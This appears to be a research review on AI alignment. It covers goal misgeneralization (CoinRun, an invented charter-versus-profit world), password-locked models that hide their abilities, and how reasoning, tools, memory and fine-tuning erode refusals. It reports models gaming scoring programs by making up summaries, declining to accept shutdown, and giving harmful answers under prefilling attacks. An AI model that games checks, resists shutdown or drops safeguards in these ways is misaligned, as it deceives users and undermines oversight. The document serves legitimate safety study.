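Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from examples that are all correct. If two goals require the same actions throughout training, the training does not determine which one the system learns. An experimenter can find out which one it learned by changing the situation so that the goals require different actions. Goal misgeneralization is the researchers' term for cases where the system remains competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

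*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label in training is right, the agent might learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the human engineer would say about it. These two goals produce different labels only for code that fools the engineer, so the agent could learn the wrong goal without making any errors in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal developers supply is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. This example is different because the developers' feedback contains no mistake.

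Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a prompt or a little extra training would quickly get it to perform well. They illustrate this condition with an agent in a simulated 3D world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its own penalties.

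### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it, rewarding only the coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

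Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so it had not learned to ignore coins entirely.

It is also unclear whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall or simply to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the component that chooses actions had apparently learned different wrong goals. "Goal" therefore describes the agent's behaviour here and need not correspond to anything the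 network represents as a goal.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was obviously wrong, because the agent had no way to tell from its training whether the colour or the shape mattered.

### How much revealing data is enough

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the wrong goal, in this case by heading for the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. Suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that the total reward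 in any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always heads for the corner gets full reward on the other levels, so

average reward lost ≤ α.

Real training does not find a perfect agent. If training can only be relied on to come within some margin ε of the best possible average, it may produce the corner-seeking agent whenever α ≤ ε. In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid this in two environments and about 1% in a third.

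An adversarial curriculum can work with fewer distinguishing levels. It keeps selecting levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it sees more of those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of this method worked with 1% distinguishing levels. But the method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In a harder task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

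The curriculum also has to include distinguishing levels or be able to create them. This is a serious limitation if the sharp left turn hypothesis is right, because the revealing situations may be within reach only for a more capable system. OpenMind's staff could not easily have trained their system on realistic chances to avoid shutdown while it was still too weak to recognize or use them.

### When the agent's own skill causes the shift

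In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin. Shah and colleagues also built an environment, Tree Gridworld, in which the agent causes the change itself. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It learns continuously, and the environment never resets.

At first the agent chops so clumsily that there are usually plenty of trees. Any improvement in its chopping raises its reward, so its experience is consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Then it becomes good enough to clear almost the whole forest, and its reward drops to nearly zero for a long time. It eventually learns to leave trees alone when few remain. In other runs, where the minimum regrowth rate is zero, the agent drives the trees extinct, which makes recovery impossible.

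Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a sharp left turn, because a gain in ability causes the failure. In the extinction runs, the failure is also permanent. However, the agent had no alignment property to lose, since the forest survived early on only because the agent was bad at chopping. The gain was also in the single skill that the reward encouraged, with no sign of new abilities in other domains.

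These examples don't show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of theirs to display it, although they did not design the one in which an agent followed the wrong bot to do so.

### A charter or a profit

A curriculum shift is a deliberate, abrupt change in a system's training data, tasks or reward. It can create an ambiguity and later resolve it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every training question was option A. The models learned to favour option A, even though all the training data was accurate. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this bias, but unevenly.

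Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, went further by first giving a model a motivation they wanted it to keep. They used alignment midtraining, which takes place between pretraining and post-training and trains a model on documents about desired behaviour. Their documents described an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one set, the clerks follow a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with three further rules for breaking ties. In the other set, the clerks maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

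After midtraining and some general instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments for which both motives gave the same answer. In one of them, five crews bid for a voyage of difficulty 4. Only a crew called Kest has a skill rating of at least 4, and its total price is also the lowest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next cheapest, so Kest is the correct choice under either motive. The researchers then tested the models on voyages where the correct choice under the charter was not the cheapest crew, and cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest on average.

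The main results are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of these test voyages on which the model followed the charter.

| Midtraining | All 8,192 examples ambiguous | 164 examples (2%) favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million tokens about the charter | 90% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens about the charter | 89% | 17% |
| 190 million tokens of unrelated text | 37% | 5% |

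With ambiguous examples, the charter documents raised the rate from 37% to 90%. Changing 164 examples nearly erased this effect, and using five times as much midtraining barely helped. The model also began to follow the charter less often as the price of doing so rose. Examples favouring the charter also weakened the effect of midtraining on profit, though less completely. A model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, and 46% after fine-tuning in which 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

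The other 8,028 fine-tuning examples fit both motives equally well, so only these 164 distinguished between them. This may explain how so few examples could outweigh so much midtraining. CoinRun is similar, except that the 2% of training that distinguished between the goals taught the agent the intended one, while these 164 examples taught the model the unintended one.

Midtraining was somewhat more effective when the rest of the data supported the desired behaviour. Baines and colleagues partly reproduced an earlier experiment in which the fine-tuning examples followed a written specification of good conduct. When they replaced 2% of the examples with ones that violated it, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 31% of simulated agent tasks, up from 6%. Without midtraining, it misbehaved in 65%.

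The results also call for caution because the researchers trained most models only once per condition, and the main experiment uses one simple invented world. They also expect that leading AI companies have more effective midtraining methods than the public ones the researchers copied.

### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

Developers hope that midtraining will make a model behave well in situations that later training leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on examples that favoured the charter, but left out cases that depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew: the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break based on how often a crew had deferred work. The midtraining documents covered both rules.

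The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not they had read about the charter in midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rate from 19% to 53% and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. This improvement depended partly on worked examples of the two rules in the midtraining documents. It shrank when the researchers removed the examples and described the rules only in general terms.

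In a second setting, the researchers taught models about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only half of its unusual rules. In the GLM model with the most midtraining, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the others fell from 75% to 50%. None of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the other rules, and the model got better at writing Python 4 programs overall. These are rules of syntax, not safety rules, but the result is a fairly clear case of training that improves a model's performance while weakening behaviour that the training does not demonstrate.

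### Reinforcement learning, and what the model professes

The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments, so the reward never favoured profit over the charter. Because they needed a model that could reason reliably, they switched to Gemma 4 26B and added the weight changes from midtraining to its finished public version.

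When this model answered without written reasoning, charter midtraining made a difference of only about 8 percentage points after reinforcement learning, much less than after supervised fine-tuning. With or without the charter documents, the model ended up choosing profit in a small majority of cases. When it reasoned in writing, midtraining had a moderate effect at the start, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced. (The effects of midtraining also tended to disappear in an OpenAI experiment as models learned to reason.) The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. It is unclear whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

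Conversation would not have revealed the change that the 164 examples made in GLM-4.5-Air. Baines and colleagues quizzed the model on the charter, asked it how it would choose a crew, and gave it everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour a fairness policy when another supplier is cheaper. The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the version that followed it 13% of the time gave much the same answers. Both could answer questions about the charter, and both stated about the same preference for following rules over making a profit. A test for a sharp left turn therefore has to measure what the model does on the task.

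### A change in behaviour without a new ability

One possible explanation for this mismatch is that training can change which of several existing policies a model follows while leaving the policies themselves, and the knowledge behind them, intact. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model to work this way. They describe its behaviour as a mixture,

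π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x),

where πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to prompt x, and wᵢ is the weight of that policy. In an idealized version with fixed policies, they proved that reinforcement learning drives the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward towards zero. How the surviving policies behave outside the training tasks makes no difference.

Gemma 3 1B, a small model, was first fine-tuned to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets differed only in their labels.

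The original Gemma model already scored 65% on the same questions, so reinforcement learning had mostly restored an ability that the imitation of Alice and Bob had obscured. Without that baseline, an experimenter might think that the model had gained an ability and lost some good behaviour in the process. The researchers also put the refusals there in advance, so their result shows only that this kind of failure is possible. The 164 profit examples may have worked by a similar kind of selection, but nobody has tested this.

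Unlike CoinRun and Tree Gridworld, the charter experiment includes an alignment-like property that training produced and researchers measured before it failed, but it doesn't include a capability jump. Both versions of GLM-4.5-Air practised the same task on the same number of examples, and one abandoned the charter because some of its examples rewarded doing so. The CoinRun agent likewise was no better at running and jumping after the researchers moved the coin. To test Soares's hypothesis in the charter world, an experimenter would have to keep every example ambiguous, make the model suddenly much more capable, and see whether it still chose the more expensive crew.

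## Producing a jump by switching on a withheld ability

The charter experiment lacked a sudden gain in capability. One way to produce such a gain is to keep a model from using an ability it already has, then switch that ability on. The experimenter can give the same alignment test just before and just after the switch, with little or no training in between.

### Learning an ability and gaining access to it

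Some abilities stay hidden without anyone deliberately withholding them. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. A generator can draw these only if it has learned to vary colour and size separately.

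The researchers tracked each generator's progress in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each property of the image. A separate network judged whether the colour and size of the generated circles were right. If 90% of them had the right colour and 20% the right size, the generator was at the point (0.9, 0.2), and a perfect generator would be at (1, 1). How fast a generator learned a property depended on what the researchers call its concept signal,

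σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|,

where G is the process that turns a list of properties z into an image. The signal for colour, for example, is larger if the red and the blue contrast more strongly.

A generator's path first headed towards a familiar kind of circle that had only the more conspicuous property right, then turned sharply towards (1, 1). To find out what had changed, Park and colleagues tried two unusual ways of requesting small blue circles from saved copies of one generator. They either adjusted its internal activity in the direction representing a property such as blue, or asked for a more extreme blue than usual. In all five runs, both methods worked from about 6,000 training steps onwards, which was also when the path turned. Ordinary requests started to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never did in others.

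The generator therefore gained the ability suddenly, and only later learned to use it in response to ordinary requests. Another generator, tested with photographs of celebrities, still could not draw women with hats on request after 2 million steps, but it did so when the researchers intervened on its internal activity. These generators had no alignment property to lose, and most of the images were very simple. But the delay could distort any before-and-after comparison. An experimenter who tested at 7,000 steps with ordinary requests would think the jump had not happened yet, although the generator already had the ability.

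### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding version, a model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The size of the jump in performance is the difference between the scores with and without the password, so an experimenter can measure it in advance and adjust it by choosing a different weak model to imitate.

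The researchers found that evaluators without the password could usually uncover the hidden ability with a little fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice exam MMLU required a few hundred. Demonstrations in one subject also improved performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. A very small amount of training can therefore produce a jump in several domains at once, as in the optional claim 1a. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but not when the locked model almost never found a good answer to reinforce.

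Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure alignment, but their method would suit an experiment on the sharp left turn. An experimenter could train a locked model to follow the charter without showing it the password, then test it with and without the password in the prompt. The weights would be the same in both tests, so a difference in behavior could not be due to later training overwriting the charter. The model might still behave differently just because the password makes the prompt look unfamiliar, so the experimenter would also need to test a model whose password unlocks nothing.

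### More time to reason

Extra reasoning time, tools and memory can also raise a model's performance without changing its weights, and they are closer to the mechanisms that proponents of the hypothesis describe. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper measured accuracy in mathematics and the share of harmful requests that received an answer another model judged harmful.

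| Model | Mathematics, thinking off | Mathematics, thinking on | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 35.1% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 43.1% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.7% | 42.9% | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.7% | 42.1% | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The result for Qwen3-32B looks a lot like a small sharp left turn, since its accuracy and its rate of harmful answers both more than tripled. But Qwen3-30B-A3B gave nearly twice as many harmful answers with thinking on, while its mathematics hardly improved. Its rate of harmful answers rose by about 7 percentage points, similar to the increases for the two smallest models, which gained more than 26 points in mathematics. Thinking mode must therefore be able to weaken refusals in some way other than by increasing ability, unless the mathematics test missed an important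 gain.

Yan and colleagues found a possible reason inside Qwen3-4B. Some of its attention heads support refusal, and they attend to the empty space that the prompt contains when thinking is off. When thinking is on, the model's reasoning fills that space. If refusal depends partly on the space being empty, switching on thinking would weaken refusal regardless of the reasoning's quality.

Results for other models and alignment properties are mixed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether they would be okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's barely changed. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. These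 figures also measure only what the models said, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preferences it expressed were real.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models for specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way that the developers or users did not intend. In one of the eight settings, a model must complete a set of tasks such as summarizing an article, but the file for one task is empty. The scoring program checks little more than the format, so the model can score well by making up a summary. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more overall at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.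 *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a steadier trend for GPT-5-mini, which took more shortcuts as its effort setting rose.

More reasoning can also make a model safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), GPT-oss-120b had to infer harmful intent from information in a long text, and it responded more safely at higher reasoning effort regardless of the text's length. Extra reasoning probably helps when the harm is hard to notice. If so, the model failed at low effort partly because it lacked capability, and a higher safety score would not show that its alignment had improved.

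An experimenter also can't assume that a higher effort setting will produce a capability jump. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that, across eight models and four benchmarks, higher effort often raised overall success but could also make a model fail tasks it had solved at lower effort. The experimenter therefore has to measure the capability gain as well as the alignment property.

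The failures may not be consistent, either. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is error that repeats across attempts, and variance is inconsistency between them. When models reasoned longer, variance made up a larger share of their error. Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in most cases, so the budget alone does not explain the increase. A system like OpenMind's would resist shutdown fairly consistently, so an experimenter should run each alignment test many times. A model that accepts shutdown in one attempt and refuses it in the next has become less reliable, but there is little reason to think it has acquired a new goal.

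### Tools and memory

Tools can add abilities that a model lacks on its own. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let a small LLaMA model look things up on Wikipedia, which raised the average quality of its answers on one test from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale. Its refusal rate fell from 80% to 50% on a set of prompts about bias and from 98% to 86% on a set of harmful requests. Instructions to check for ethical problems brought these rates back to 78% and 97%. So this model could still recognize what it should refuse, though the same instructions worked less well for some other models and tools.

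Refusals may weaken for reasons other than the added ability. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that handle both images and text a set of tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. On average, the models failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often with the tools than without them. The failure rate was 34.0% with a working zoom tool and 34.2% with a fake one that returned the original image and so gave the models no new information. Failures became more common as models made more tool calls, and repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced them. Most likely, the models lose track of the request among the tool outputs.

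Changing how a model works does not always affect its alignment. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models with three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety scores by only 0.8 points. The third lowered them by 7.3 points, but it also removed the answer options from many multiple-choice questions. Changing a question's format could by itself move a score by 5 to 20 points. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so these results do not contradict the findings on harmful requests.

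The largest drop came from giving an agent notes on its past work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts. When they put these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The success rate of these requests rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had changed the agent's weights or shown it harmful examples, so this is close to what proponents expect from learning outside gradient descent. However, the comparison measured only the agent's safety, not how much the notes improved its programming. A test with equally long but useless notes would help to show whether the strategies or the longer prompt caused the drop.

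In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave models hand-written records of past actions and the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time did what had worked before, to the detriment of the user or someone else affected by the outcome. One medical agent offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. But the records favoured such habits, so this failure need not involve any gain in ability.

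A model can also learn to use its existing abilities on a new kind of input. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found that models that had learned to work with an unfamiliar form of text often kept most of their task performance while complying with far more harmful requests. GPT-4.1 mini, whose training had included some harmful examples, complied 74.3% of the time instead of 13.3%.

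### Whether a jump in access is the right kind of jump

The main objection to these methods is that the model already had the ability when the developers aligned it. Alignment training adjusts the same network that contains the hidden ability, so it may influence how the model uses that ability once it is unlocked. A model that learns a new ability after alignment training would not have this protection. Switching on an ability without changing the weights also cannot reproduce the mechanism in which a general method replaces a network's narrow rules.

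The objection is weaker for some of the other proposed mechanisms. A capability overhang also releases skills that the model had before the jump, and giving a model more time to think does not require changing its weights. Results from the image generators suggest that even in an ordinary training run, an ability can form some time before it suddenly becomes accessible. Notes and retrieved documents can also give a model information it did not have when its developers aligned it.

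Password locks may also be shallower than natural barriers to an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small transformers that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Locking the model from the start would therefore make the experiment somewhat more realistic, although a password is still a much simpler condition than whatever hides abilities in ordinary models.

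Because alignment training has a chance to shape the hidden ability, the experiment would be more informative if alignment failed than if it held. If a model abandoned the charter when a password unlocked its abilities, and a comparison model with a useless password did not, a capability jump would have broken an alignment property despite that training. A model that kept to the charter might still abandon it after learning something new.

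## Whether alignment survives later supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Switching on a hidden ability doesn't change a model's weights, but most new abilities come from further training, which does. An experimenter therefore needs to know how further training alone affects alignment before asking what a capability jump adds.

Early results were discouraging. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) took two models that normally refused harmful requests and trained them for one pass through ordinary instruction datasets. Two of these datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday requests with answers, and the third, LLaVA-Instruct, adds images. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade.

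| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from fine-tuning worse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca can substantially disrupt refusals. Reducing how much the examples pushed the weights directly against the safety training lessened the damage but did not prevent it, so the general drift caused by harmless training seems to be sufficient.

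### Changes in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed the explanation that safety training had mostly taught models how to begin their answers. They compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with the base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

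Starting a model's answer with a refusal is nearly enough to prevent harmful answers, even without safety training. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, a prefilling attack that started the safety-trained model's answer with just five tokens of a harmful one succeeded 42.1% of the time.

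The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation | harmful opening).

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts to comply with a harmful request from 0.7 to 0.01, but leaves the probability that it continues once it has started at 0.9. The probability of a full harmful response falls from 63% to about 1%, and the model looks safe. If later training raises the first probability to 0.3, the probability of a full harmful response goes back up to 27%, because the second probability never changed. Ordinary safety training does little to lower the second probability. People don't write examples in which an assistant starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning is almost never penalized for a harmful continuation.

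Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with a penalty for changing their predictions of the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This is strong evidence that much of the loss of alignment happens in the opening words, at least in Llama-2. Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always weaken alignment much, since the same summaries raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0% without the penalty.

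*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow in this sense. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that some fine-tuning data resembles the alignment data. Soares uses "shallow" to mean alignment that fails to generalize, whereas a refusal that depends on its first five tokens is fragile at any level of capability.

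### Forgetting, drift and new goals

A rise in harmful answers can have different causes. One is forgetting, in which new training overwrites the weights behind the old behaviour because no example exercises it any more. Another is drift back towards the pretrained model, which was shaped by far more data than alignment training uses. A model could also adopt a new goal that conflicts with the old behaviour. This last cause most resembles what happens to OpenMind's system.

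Comparing the model with its state before alignment training helps identify drift. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) makes this comparison for two public versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often each version chose murder or exfiltration (taking data out without permission) in simulated scenarios. The original model did so in roughly 40–46% of cases, and alignment training had greatly reduced this rate. They then trained both versions on harmless examples that Qwen had written.

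Misbehaviour rose back towards the original level. At its worst point, the version with only supervised alignment training had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the version that had also gone through alignment midtraining. Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction is more reliable than the exact size. This looks more like drift than a new goal, since the model was returning to its earlier behaviour.

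Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an equation for why alignment is so easy to reverse. In the simplest case each answer is one word, and training on one word does not directly affect the model's scores for others. Let S be the probability of an aligned answer. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities of word i among the model's aligned and non-aligned answers, and pᵢ its frequency in the new training data. A small training step with learning rate η then changes S by approximately

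ΔS = η S(1 − S) [ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ² ].

The first sum is the pull of the new data, which is small if that data is unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues call the other two terms the rebound force. The sum of aᵢ² is large when the model always refuses in the same few words. Suppose S is 0.9, the first sum is zero, and non-aligned answers are spread evenly over 100 words. The bracket is about −0.45 if the model has two equally common refusals and about −0.04 if it has 20, so safety erodes a tenth as fast with 20.

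Experiments supported this prediction. The researchers taught base models to refuse, using datasets that ranged from one fixed template to refusals in many styles, and then trained them on Alpaca. At equal levels of safety, models trained on more uniform refusals lost safety faster. However, the rebound force works against whichever kind of answer dominates, so it also makes misaligned models easy to correct. It therefore better explains why alignment is unstable than why a model should return to its pretrained level in particular.

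Retraining a model can reveal whether it has forgotten its alignment training. Huang and colleagues reversed a model's alignment until its score was near its original level, then repeated the alignment training. The longer the first round of that training had lasted, the faster the model relearned. Some trace of the first round must have survived, even though it wasn't visible in the score. The safety version of this test used unsafe examples for the reversal, so reversal with harmless data might leave a different trace.

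A new goal is harder to rule out, because a model that helps with any request and a model whose goal is to cause harm would both fail a test made up of harmful requests. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to look at what the model does when nobody has asked for harm.

### How much safety survives helpfulness training

Most of these tests concern refusals in conversation. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents that use simulated tools and found much less erosion. The 144 tasks come from the ToolEmu benchmark, and most are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient "a larger dosage of Metformin" without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

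Plaut expected to start with safe models and see helpfulness training make them less safe. But all the open models tested were already unsafe on these tasks, so Plaut first trained four of them for safety using direct preference optimization, then trained them for helpfulness with the same method. Other language models graded safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3 on held-out tasks.

Retention, which Plaut calls persistence, is the share of the safety gain that survives the second round:

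retention = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A value of 1 means helpfulness training did not reduce the model's safety, and 0 means the model was no safer than it would have been without safety training. For example, Phi 4 scored 1.55 after helpfulness training alone, 2.66 after safety training alone and 2.39 after both. Its retention was therefore (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55) ≈ 0.76.

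The setting β controls how strongly training holds a model near its starting point, and the lower value allows more change.

| Model | Retention at β = 0.05 | Retention at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The value above 1 is probably noise. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training erased nearly all of its effect, with an average retention of 0.11 at the lower β and 0.04 at the higher one.

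Retention varied more than these averages show. Each model was graded by a different evaluator from the one whose scores had guided its training, and Phi 4's retention at β = 0.05 works out at 0.97 with one arrangement and 0.62 with the other. More importantly, the helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo the effects of safety training, which would make high retention less meaningful. Plaut doubts this but could not rule it out, and the published scores give some reason to suspect it. Averaged over the four models, helpfulness was about 2.2 both before any of this training and after helpfulness training alone. When helpfulness training followed safety training, it raised helpfulness only from about 1.5 to 1.6.

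### Reinforcing beneficial traits

Alignment training can also aim for durability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk, in conversations that made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment and benefit than one given the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. When they rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations instead, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of ten evaluations, so the reward seems to have mattered more than the subject matter.

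They then tried to undo the alignment by fine-tuning the model to give false or unsafe medical advice. This is a harsher test than Alpaca, and similar training has caused emergent misalignment in other models. The comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. Higher scores are better on every evaluation, including the one named "Misalignment".

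| Evaluation | Fall after trait training | Fall without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Alignment Questions | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Model Spec Compliance | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| HealthBench | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trait-trained model the damage spread much less to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that this comparison, unlike their main one, was not matched for compute. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, whether or not it rewards beneficial traits. A fair test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the model that had only standard reinforcement learning.

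### Erosion without a capability jump

All these experiments further train a model that has already been aligned, and the model usually gains little capability. The medical fine-tuning made OpenAI's models worse at medicine, and Plaut's helpfulness training mostly affected how readily an agent acted. These experiments test how fragile alignment is, and a system that passed them all could still fail when it became much more capable.

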